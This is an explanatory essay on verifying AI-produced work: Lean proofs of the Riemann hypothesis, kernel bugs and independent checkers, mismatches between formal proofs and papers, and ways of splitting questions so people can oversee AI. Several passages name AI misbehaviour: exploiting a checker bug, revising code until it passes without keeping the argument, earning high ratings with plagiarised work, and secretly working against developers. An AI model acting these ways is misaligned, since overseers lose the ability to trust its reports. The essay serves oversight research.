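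Alpöge didn't have to write his own statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already had one that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows what each condition does by removing it. The zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, so without the first condition −2 would be a counterexample. The second condition is there because of a quirk of Lean. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has a meaningless one there, about −0.977. The first formal statement that the mathematician David Loeffler announced left this condition out, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the meaningless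 value had been 0, Loeffler's statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. The value isn't 0, so the condition makes no difference.

The release proves five theorems, some of them about functions related to the zeta function, and their statements take about twenty lines. A person only has to read those lines to learn what the 17 million lines establish, though the reader also relies on Mathlib's definitions of the terms. An overseer who can't read Lean could have someone translate the statements into English, then test them with the smallest and strangest values, such as 0 in the misstated Fermat theorem.

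### Does the code compile?

Compiling a proof means having Lean work through every file, build the complete argument and pass it to the kernel. This requires no mathematical understanding, but it can take a very large computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put it in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, in case the AI-written code deleted his files, and soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

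Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without an error. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people had compiled the code by the next day, and all of them got the same exported proof file.

### Does it prove that statement?

Code can compile without proving the theorem it appears to prove. It may contain a "sorry". It may add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and the axiom may amount to the conclusion. It may also give a familiar name to an unfamiliar definition, so that a theorem about "the zeta function" is about something simpler.

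Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and any "sorry" appears in that list. For all five theorems in the release, the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms. To guard against altered definitions, community members wrote a separate file containing the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and importing only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this file with Alpöge's theorem and found that the statements were the same. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files in the build with the official copies, and they matched byte for byte.

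### Does it exploit a bug in the checker?

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker, both accepted the disproof.

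de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that two unrelated bugs were involved. The kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but the copy in question was a week old and had a different bug, which its author had already fixed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. The Lean team produced a fix within an hour of receiving a bug report.

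Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thought the episode cast doubt on the idea of a second checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later, de Moura gave some examples. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI that specialises in security to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every bug the AI found. Those bugs came from a deliberate search, and neither Paulson nor de Moura reports a case in which a second checker exposed a false theorem that people were ready to believe. Still, a second checker clearly adds some protection if users keep it up to date.

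A better solution is a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes one called con-leche. Claude wrote it under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that this guarantee assumes that a standard kind of set theory contains no contradictions, that Lean's ordinary kernel was right to accept the proof about con-leche, and that the compiler correctly turns con-leche into a working program. To reduce the risk of a compiler bug, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler bug would then do harm only if it occurred in both languages.

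Lean's logic could also have a flaw that every correct checker would reproduce. Logicians had already shown that the logic is free of contradictions exactly when a slightly extended version of ordinary set theory is. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved the stronger result that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in that set theory. Anyone who trusts the set theory therefore has little reason to distrust Lean's logic.

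Sutherland's results from the evening of 20 November and the certificate of the following day name five checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

| Checker | Relation to Lean's own kernel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | The official program | Accepted all 175,187 modules on 20 November. |
| nanoda | Written independently, in Rust | Accepted the whole exported proof the same day, in about 28 minutes. |
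| con-leche | Written in Lean, with a proof of its reliability | The newest version accepted the whole export the same day, in just over 3 minutes. An older version could not process one of the definitions. |
| lean4lean | Follows the official kernel closely | Accepted every module the same day, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps. |
| con-ron | A Rust translation of con-leche | An older version could not process the proof on 20 November. The certificate of 21 November lists con-ron among the checkers used. |

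The certificate also refers to several unnamed independent checkers. The five named ones provide closer to three independent checks, since lean4lean shares much of its design with the official kernel (and had the same bug in July) and con-ron copies con-leche. The checkers also worked on an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not reach. An error would have to get past all of this, and Breitner has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. People now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't yet know why.

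On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Sutherland checked this version too, and noticed that it used a different edition of Mathlib. The main definitions were the same in both editions, but some of the definitions they depend on differed, and nobody had formally checked that the two sets of statements were equivalent. Artificial Wasteland reports this caveat without resolving it.

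### Where people are still needed

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case for Buzzard's first question because Mathlib already contained everything needed to state it. The Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, is much harder to state in Lean. One proposed statement takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, because the library does not yet define several of the simpler ideas the conjecture uses. Someone has to write those definitions correctly before a machine can certify any answer, and someone else has to read them. Missing definitions can therefore block certification even when the question is clear to experts.

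The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. The file containing the theorem's statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which hold the essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the unusual groups on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

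A successful proof is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions but poor evidence against others. Suppose the theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a list. If a faulty definition removes a real group from the list, the theorem becomes false and the proof should fail. But if it adds something that doesn't belong, the theorem is still true but less informative, and the proof goes through.

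OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 raises the simpler difficulty that readers can overlook what the code proves. The company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 722 AI-written papers about 372 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). A day later it withdrew three of the papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one contained a sign error and the other two relied on its construction. None of the three came with Lean code. A kernel would have rejected the faulty step, but more than half of the 722 papers had no Lean code, so a single mistake among them is not very surprising.

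Of the 290 theorems that did come with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result, so a reader who took the presence of Lean code as a certificate for that result would be wrong about one time in eight. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main result, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before some of the formal versions were finished.

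People make the same mistake about their own work. Artificial Wasteland publishes pages about mathematics supported by Lean files, and in *The Footprint Moved* it applied Buzzard's questions to 26 of those files. Six checkers accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

### A certified theorem and an uncertified text

A Lean proof may differ from the written proof released with it, even when the main theorem is the same in both. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" under an outside force, and released both a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that they differ.

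They first show how this can happen with a short algebra example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). Setting x to 0 shows the error, because the expression equals 1 and the faulty factors give −1. The model wrote a correct proof instead, and Lean accepted it. Somebody who saw only the faulty argument and the successful check might conclude that the argument was right.

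One lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper bounds the size of the derivatives, up to some order m, of the solution to a simpler equation, using derivatives of the input up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs input derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. The paper's argument sums a series whose terms shrink like an inverse cube, while the Lean argument uses one whose terms shrink like an inverse fourth power. In a later step, which bounds an effect of the fluid's pressure, the Lean proof uses different inequalities from the paper's, and its bound contains an extra quantity.

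Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. The Lean proof establishes the theorem differently from the paper, so it certifies the theorem but not the paper's text. Someone who only wants to know whether blowup can happen can rely on the certificate. But a mathematician who uses the paper's m + 4 bound elsewhere can't, and neither can a student who assumes that a machine has checked the explanation.

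Having an AI translate the Lean proof back into English does not remove the problem, because somebody then has to check that translation. Meta tried to use AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and relied mostly on other AIs to check that the translations preserved the meaning. Hales lists the project among the year's milestones. But one Lean user examined a book for which Meta reported translating 56% of the target statements, and could not find a translated statement without a fatal error. Another user found that the algebraic geometry results the AI had proved seemed to be ones already in Mathlib.

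### Why no program can translate everything faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument starts with a textbook containing a long list of polynomial equations, each involving a number n and at least nine other unknowns. The textbook's author picks one equation and defines N as the smallest n for which it has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r to 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

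The algebra is trivial if r exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then N and r don't exist, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. Lean doesn't prevent the translation, because its function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. For example, the simpler equation x + y = n, with unknowns x and y, has a solution for every n (let x be n and y be 0), so N does not exist. But Lean sets N to 0 and r to 1, and accepts the proof.

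To refuse in exactly the right cases, the translator would have to determine whether N exists. Mathematicians have shown that for any computer program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. Determining whether N exists then amounts to determining whether the program runs forever on some input. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. The question about N is harder still, since even a machine that could solve the halting problem would sometimes fail to answer it. Bastounis and colleagues use more complicated definitions to produce a series of such questions with no upper limit on their difficulty.

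So no translator can, for every text, either translate it faithfully or correctly report that it has no faithful translation. A program could still translate most texts well, or answer "I don't know" when it can't decide. It could also add "if N exists" to the theorem, where a reader would see it. The result is about all possible texts and implies little about any particular one. It doesn't affect the kernel's work, because the kernel starts from a formal statement and doesn't process the English.

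The result also doesn't explain the differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. Those arise because, as Bastounis and colleagues describe, an AI keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards the AI for keeping the original argument. Developers could improve this process without contradicting the theorem, although Bastounis and colleagues regard trustworthy translation as a major open problem.

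### Answers with no formal statement

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but thinks doing so is basically an appeal to authority. He also draws on Descartes to explain that mathematicians can demand near-total certainty because they study abstract objects, while knowledge about the world comes through the senses, which can mislead us.

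A programmer could formalize a diagnosis of pneumonia by writing a medical rule in Lean, adding the patient's symptoms and an X-ray finding as axioms, and having the kernel confirm that the diagnosis follows. The kernel could not check whether the shadow on the X-ray is there or whether the rule is good medicine. This might still be useful, because the list of axioms would show the doctor exactly which assumptions to question.

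Policies are harder to formalise because people disagree about what the words mean as well as about the facts. To prove that a higher minimum wage reduces poverty, someone would first have to choose a measure of poverty, a time period and a model of how employers respond. Someone else could choose a different model and prove the opposite, and a kernel could correctly accept both proofs.

A machine may be able to certify some parts of an argument that an AI system is safe to release. For example, engineers might prove that a program never sends data to an address outside an approved list. That proof would not rule out the system persuading someone at an approved address to pass the data on.

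## Splitting a hard question into parts that people can check

When nobody can state a question in a formal language, people may still be able to check the answer in parts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. No proof checker can settle that, and it takes about ten years to find out how a design performs. But the question can be split into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and how often it would run late. The cost question can be split further, into questions such as what similar projects have cost and how this one differs from them.

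Leaf questions are the final parts of a decomposed question, small enough for a person to answer directly. An overseer who can't judge a whole transit plan might still be able to judge its leaf questions, or assign them to people who can.

### A novel in 111 pieces

Suppose an overseer wants a reliable 120-word summary of a 120,000-word novel, and nobody has time to read the book. They cut it into 100 passages of 1,200 words, and someone summarises each passage in 120 words. They join the summaries in order, ten at a time, to make ten texts of 1,200 words, and someone summarises each of those in 120 words. Those ten summaries form a final text of 1,200 words, which someone summarises in 120 words to produce the summary of the book.

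That makes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 tasks, each with at most 1,200 words to read. The reading totals 133,200 words, 11% more than the book, but each task is less than 1% of that total.

The tree also lets an overseer check a claim without reading the whole book. To check a claim in the final summary that the butler stole a ring, the overseer can look for the theft in the ten summaries that the final one was based on, then in the ten summaries used to write the relevant one, then in the original passage. That takes at most 3,600 words of reading, or 3% of the book.

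Omissions are much harder to check. The final summary keeps one word in a thousand, and a detail reaches it only if three people in turn keep it. If one of them drops the theft, the final summary contains nothing for the overseer to trace.

### Many people, or many copies of one

The research organisation Ought studied this way of working under the name factored cognition. In the thought experiment that opens Ought's *Factored Cognition*, you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you see its answer immediately. Together you do about 25 hours of work. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, the total work done in your 15 minutes rises to more than 2,500 hours, which is over a year of full-time work.

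The tasks have to be self-contained. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans say that someone working on one piece of a hard physics problem should be able to finish it without having seen the whole problem, or even knowing that it is about physics. In most real teams, by contrast, everyone knows the team's goal.

Paul Christiano had already described an infinitely deep version of this tree. In it, a man called Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can build it, but he offered it as a precise definition of what a person would conclude after thinking a question through properly. He said it had plenty of problems but he knew of nothing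 better.

### Training a model on the combined answers

Iterated amplification is a way to train an AI to approximate that tree. It starts with a person, H, and an untrained model, X, which answers at random.

1. H receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help. X answers it. After several subquestions, H uses the replies to answer the original question.
2. A second model learns to imitate H's part, which is choosing subquestions and combining the replies, so that H doesn't have to do this every time.
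3. The imitator and copies of X answer many new questions in the same way.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without splitting the question. The process then repeats with the improved X.

At first the model, X, is no help, so the human, H, can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones for X to answer, and X learns to answer the harder ones in a single step.

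One of Christiano and colleagues' five test tasks is like shuffling a pack of 64 cards in exactly the same way each time and asking where a given card will be after up to 63 shuffles. H can look up the effect of one shuffle. To find where a card goes after 40, H asks X where it goes after 20, then where a card in that new position goes after another 20. An odd number of shuffles needs one extra look-up. H can work out two or three shuffles without help. Once X has learned those, H can use X to handle any number up to 7. X then learns those too, and each repeat roughly doubles the range, to 15, 31 and then 63, although H never asks more than a few questions at once.

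X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Depending on the task, it needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question or combine the replies, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

However, a short program played the part of H, so the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think people probably can, since organisations often outperform individuals. The split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of X together do 10% better than one copy alone, X can still learn from the result.

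X learns only from questions and final answers, so its final version does not keep the tree and may reach its answers in a completely different way from H. An overseer who asks it about the transit system would get a recommendation with no smaller answers to inspect. The tree gives some reason to trust the training, but anyone who wants to check a particular recommendation has to split the question again.

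### Splitting the judgment instead of the work

In iterated amplification, a person and several copies of a model work together to produce an answer. Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), has them judge an answer instead. Developers first use a person's ratings to train an AI on a task that the person can judge alone. That AI then helps the person rate the work of a more capable AI, which later helps rate a third.

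One example is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the person rating them too long, so other AIs summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each job is easier than writing a novel, and an educated person could do or rate it. The person rating the novel bases the rating on these reports.

The reports have to cover everything that matters, because training could push any unassessed aspect of the work in an unwanted direction. If no report covers plagiarism, for example, the writer AI could earn high ratings with a stolen plot. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI propose the list of things to assess and another look for gaps in it, though the second AI may miss some.

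Another approach is to have people rate each step of an AI's written solution, as Lightman and colleagues did in 2023. Raters may also mark the final answer. Suppose a student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes. The answer, 1/4, is correct, so someone who looks only at answers would reward the method, even though it also turns 26/63 into 2/3, which is wrong. Someone who rates the steps would reject it. The AI's solution already comes in steps, so the overseer doesn't need to find a way to split the question, but judging a late step may require remembering many earlier ones.

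*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier comparison by Uesato and colleagues on mathematical word problems. Rating the steps made the reasoning more accurate than rating only the answers, but people had to provide more labels.

### What has to be true for splitting to work

All these procedures depend on four assumptions. The table shows how each could fail in the choice between transit systems.

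| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A good split exists. | Fares affect how many people travel, and the number of passengers affects the fares, so nobody can settle either question separately. |
| Someone can find it. | The list covers cost, speed and reliability, but nobody thinks to ask whether the tunnels will flood. |
| Each leaf question can get a correct answer. | One leaf question asks how many people will work from home in 20 years. |
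| Correct parts make a correct whole. | Two accurate estimates both include the price of the land, and whoever adds them up counts it twice. |

A formal proof avoids most of these problems, because Lean's kernel checks both the steps and how they fit together. For the transit system, a person has to check how the parts fit together. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) recommends being suspicious of any argument whose conclusion depends very precisely on how a large number of imprecise claims combine.

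### Testing the idea on books

In the most ambitious early test, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels in much the same way as in the 111-piece example. GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time, so a program cut up each book, and the model summarised the passages, then summarised those summaries. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some of the story so far.

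People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two. They compared each summary only with the text directly below it in the tree, so even people rating a summary of a whole book didn't have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

The final test used 40 popular books from 2020, too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's summaries out of 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, scores that some human summaries also received. On average, though, the human summaries were significantly better.

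The ratings for whole books were also lower than those for any of the separate tasks. People who compared each summary with its immediate source rated the work higher than people who knew the book did, so an overseer who checks only the parts may overestimate the quality of the whole.

Many of the summaries read like lists of events. In one summary of Barack Obama's memoir, written by a version of the model trained only on human examples, Obama introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, and the next sentence is about American policy in the Middle East. Laura was presumably important in the passage where she appears, but the summary doesn't explain why she matters to the book.

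A more serious error came from a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he is asking her to dance. The model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A person checking that summary against the same passage would have had little reason to object. Wu and colleagues expect similar trouble with mystery novels, where the importance of an early detail may become clear only at the end.

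They also found that cutting a book in different places changed the summaries considerably. An overseer could test the summaries by having the AI cut the same text in several ways, then tracing any claim that appears in only some of them.

### People who see only one piece

In its early experiments, in which people did all the work, Ought (2018) held seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants, who worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In most sessions they had about 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one or two hours. Ought thought the time limit might be making the problems harder than necessary, and planned to limit how much people could read and write instead.

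Goldhaber and Evans describe another experiment, in which 103 programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes before passing their notes and code to a stranger. A puzzle would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. The group started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

This doesn't show that the other 36 puzzles were impossible to split. Fifteen of the 40 never had more than five players in a row, and some players might not have solved the puzzles alone either. One player remembered making the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Without such a step, a player could spend ten minutes reading the notes. Forty-one players worked on one puzzle in turn, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end.

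A later experiment was closer to an overseer's situation because participants had to judge an argument that somebody else had written (Ought, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, 2020). An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim with smaller claims and short quotations from the review, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it.

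Each judge saw only one step. Some decided whether the quotations supported a smaller claim. Others assumed the smaller claims were true and decided whether the main claim followed. If the judges thought any step was weak, the whole argument failed.

Judges who saw a claim with no argument guessed correctly on 20 of 51, no better than chance. When judges assessed the full arguments step by step, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. But Ought chose the rule for combining the judgments after seeing the results. Roughly speaking, that rule let the most sceptical judge of each step decide whether it passed. Under a less extreme rule, the procedure was right 59% of the time, and about two in five of the claims it accepted were false.

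The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China, when he was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The smaller claims were that he emphasised the film's politics, that he emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, that its reception was politically charged, and that he was excited to see it spread despite the ban. Together they seem to prove the larger claim, but none of them establishes that the film's politics were the reason for his excitement. The judges didn't notice this gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, which can't show what a review leaves out.

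Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the false arguments they accepted. On average, they also rated most steps as more likely true than false, even when the expert had made up the claim. An overseer using this method should therefore ask each judge what evidence the step would need, and then whether that evidence is there.

### Finding the part that failed

Even when splitting doesn't make an answer more reliable, it can show where the answer went wrong. Reppert and colleagues, also at Ought, used this to improve programs that extract information from research papers. One task was to describe the placebo in a medical trial. They first split it into finding the relevant section of the paper and extracting the description. Then they ran the program on papers for which they had the correct answers and checked each part's output. If the program had found the wrong section, they improved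 the search. If it had found the right section but described the placebo wrongly, they worked on the extraction, sometimes by splitting it again.

After several rounds, accuracy on new papers was 65%, compared with 25% for a simpler program. Accuracy was 70% rather than 53% on whether participants had followed their treatment, and 69% rather than 38% on questions about language-processing research. However, the developers had an answer key. An overseer without one can inspect the same intermediate results, but has to decide which answers to investigate.

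Reppert and colleagues also discuss work by Press and colleagues on questions that require combining two or more facts. A model might correctly answer that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and that Warsaw is on the Vistula, yet name the wrong river when someone asks which one flows through her birthplace. When the models of 2022 got all the parts right, they still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time. Having the model split the question explicitly, by writing follow-up questions and answering them, reduced these failures.

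*Pride and Prejudice* shows why each part may need more context, but giving it less can also help. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* compares several ways of having a model show its work. In one, the model answers each subquestion in a new conversation, without seeing the original question. This makes it harder for a hint in the original question to influence the answers without appearing in the written reasoning. The written steps became a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer. An overseer might therefore have an AI answer the important subquestions both with and without the surrounding context, and investigate any answers that differ.

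### Splitting with current models

AI can now read a whole novel at once, so the main reason to split one is that the human reader has limited time. People also no longer need to do the splitting themselves. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) distinguishes between splits that people design in advance and splits that a model helps to make. A software team might always use the same stages of design, coding, review and testing. A fixed list like this is predictable but can't adapt to an unusual project. A model can tailor the list to the task, but the overseer then has to check the list as well as the answers.

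Recent systems are also more cautious about splitting at all. *Maestro Order* (2026) describes one that coordinates several AI models and splits a task only if the parts are independent or have a clear order, and each part can be verified. Otherwise it attempts the whole task and verifies the result. When it does split a task, it also verifies the combined answer, and it can change the plan after seeing how one part turns out. This caution is needed because each additional part is another chance to fail, and a failure will go unnoticed if nobody can check that part.

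People don't have to check every part. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) discusses letting a model handle the parts it is confident about and sending the others to people. This saves a lot of time, but if the model is confident and wrong, no person will see the mistake. Overseers can partly guard against this by reviewing a random sample of the confident answers, although a sample can easily miss a single planted error.

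What reviewers see before they answer also affects their judgment. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which people who saw the model's answers relied on them too much on the items where the model was least confident, which are the items this procedure sends to people. Jain and colleagues found that people did not over-rely on the model when they saw its evidence but not its conclusion. An overseer should therefore give reviewers the relevant documents for a leaf question and collect their answers before showing them the AI's.

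Code is a promising subject because a simple fact can often settle a dispute about it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine two AIs disagreeing about a large change to a program. The disagreement narrows to one function, then to a library it uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

Research reports are harder to split into parts that people can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers an overseer who has to decide whether a new AI system is safe, based on a large body of AI-generated research. One of the smaller questions might be how relevant a particular experiment is to whether the system is secretly working against its developers. Answering it still requires judgment, and experts may disagree. Splitting would still help if people can judge the smaller questions more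 reliably than the large one, but how often they can do so in this kind of research remains an open question.

Even when people can check their own parts perfectly, nobody may be able to check the balance between them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss the Habermas Machine, an AI system that reads a group's opinions and drafts a statement the members might all accept. The members criticise the draft, and the system revises it. Each member can tell whether the statement does justice to their own view without reading anybody else's. But the researchers who built the system found that its revised statements gave minority views more weight than their share of the group. A member who looked only at their own opinion couldn't have discovered this, because it required a comparison across the whole group.

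If a question doesn't split well, it may still be possible to divide the checking among experts in different fields. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking people who each know only one field which answers are wrong. Suppose an AI has to choose between four diagnoses, and no available doctor can identify the right one. A heart specialist may still be able to rule out the heart condition. Two more specialists could each rule out another, leaving the right diagnosis, provided it was among the original four.

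## Recognising questions that splitting cannot handle

People can answer each part of a question carefully and still get the whole question wrong, sometimes because small error rates compound. Suppose an answer depends on 200 leaf questions, people get each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake makes the final answer wrong. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

The overseer may not notice this, because a spot check of 20 leaf answers will find no errors about 82% of the time.

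### Checkers who make the same mistakes

An obvious remedy is to ask three people each leaf question and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them answer wrongly. If their mistakes are independent, that happens on about three questions in 10,000, and the whole answer is right 94% of the time.

But people who learned from the same textbook tend to make the same mistakes, and so do copies of the same model. If all three checkers lack a concept the question depends on, they may agree on the same wrong answer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gives a worked example in which the checkers are all right or all wrong together some of the time and independent otherwise. Applying this model to the 200 leaf questions gives the following chances that the whole answer is right.

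| How often the checkers stand or fall together | Three checkers | The most that extra checkers could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 94% | 100% |
| A tenth of the time | 78% | 82% |
| Half the time | 36% | 37% |
| Always | 13% | 13% |

Shared mistakes are also hard to see because they look like agreement. Three independent checkers who are each wrong 1% of the time should disagree on about six of the 200 questions. If an overseer has measured that error rate on questions with known answers, but the checkers never disagree on the new ones, they are probably making the same mistakes. A checker trained differently, or a model from a different company, is more useful than several extra copies of the first.

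Voting can work extremely well on some tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves. The system treated each move as a separate task and collected votes until one answer led by a set margin. If each vote is right 99% of the time and the votes are independent, a system that requires a lead of four accepts a wrong move about once in 96 million moves. Voting suits this puzzle because the next move depends only on the current position and a fixed rule, so no voter needs a concept that the others lack.

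### What the notes leave out

Most tasks carry more information from one step to the next than the positions of some discs. Tran and Kiela, whose argument Anchan and Sen discuss, point out that a summary can't contain more information than the work it summarises. A single worker who made perfect use of everything they had read would therefore do at least as well as a team whose members pass each other summaries. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites results from PlanCraft, a planning test in which each step depends on the last. Every arrangement of several AI agents did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

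No real worker makes perfect use of a long record, though. Anchan and Sen had a model reconcile a ledger one transaction at a time. They measured how much its accuracy fell as the record of its earlier work grew, and how much it lost when a fresh copy took over from notes. From these measurements, they calculated that giving each copy five transactions should start to beat using a single copy once the ledger reached around 10 transactions. They then tested ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and the split version was more accurate each time.

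An overseer can run a small version of this test by giving one worker a short case to do alone and having a group do the same case in parts. If the group does worse even though each person handled their part correctly, the notes probably leave out something important.

### Understanding that does not fit into a short task

Some questions need an idea that nobody in the group has. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (Zhu, 2019) asks whether a tree of people answering subquestions could match the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who compiled nearly 3,900 results, often through flashes of insight he couldn't explain.

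One of Zhu's examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. If n is between 50 and 500, which house is it?

A tree of people could solve this. If the house is number x, the two totals are equal exactly when x² = n(n + 1)/2, so 451 people could each test one value of n. The person testing n = 288 would find that 288 × 289 / 2 is 41,616, which is 204², so the answer is house 204.

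Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction (a fraction that contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. One such fraction is 1/(6 − 1/(6 − 1/(6 − …))). Cutting it off after one, two, three and four sixes gives 1/6, 6/35, 35/204 and 204/1189, whose denominators are the house numbers that solve the puzzle for longer and longer streets. Someone reading a list of answers might eventually notice the pattern, but none of the 451 people needed to think of it.

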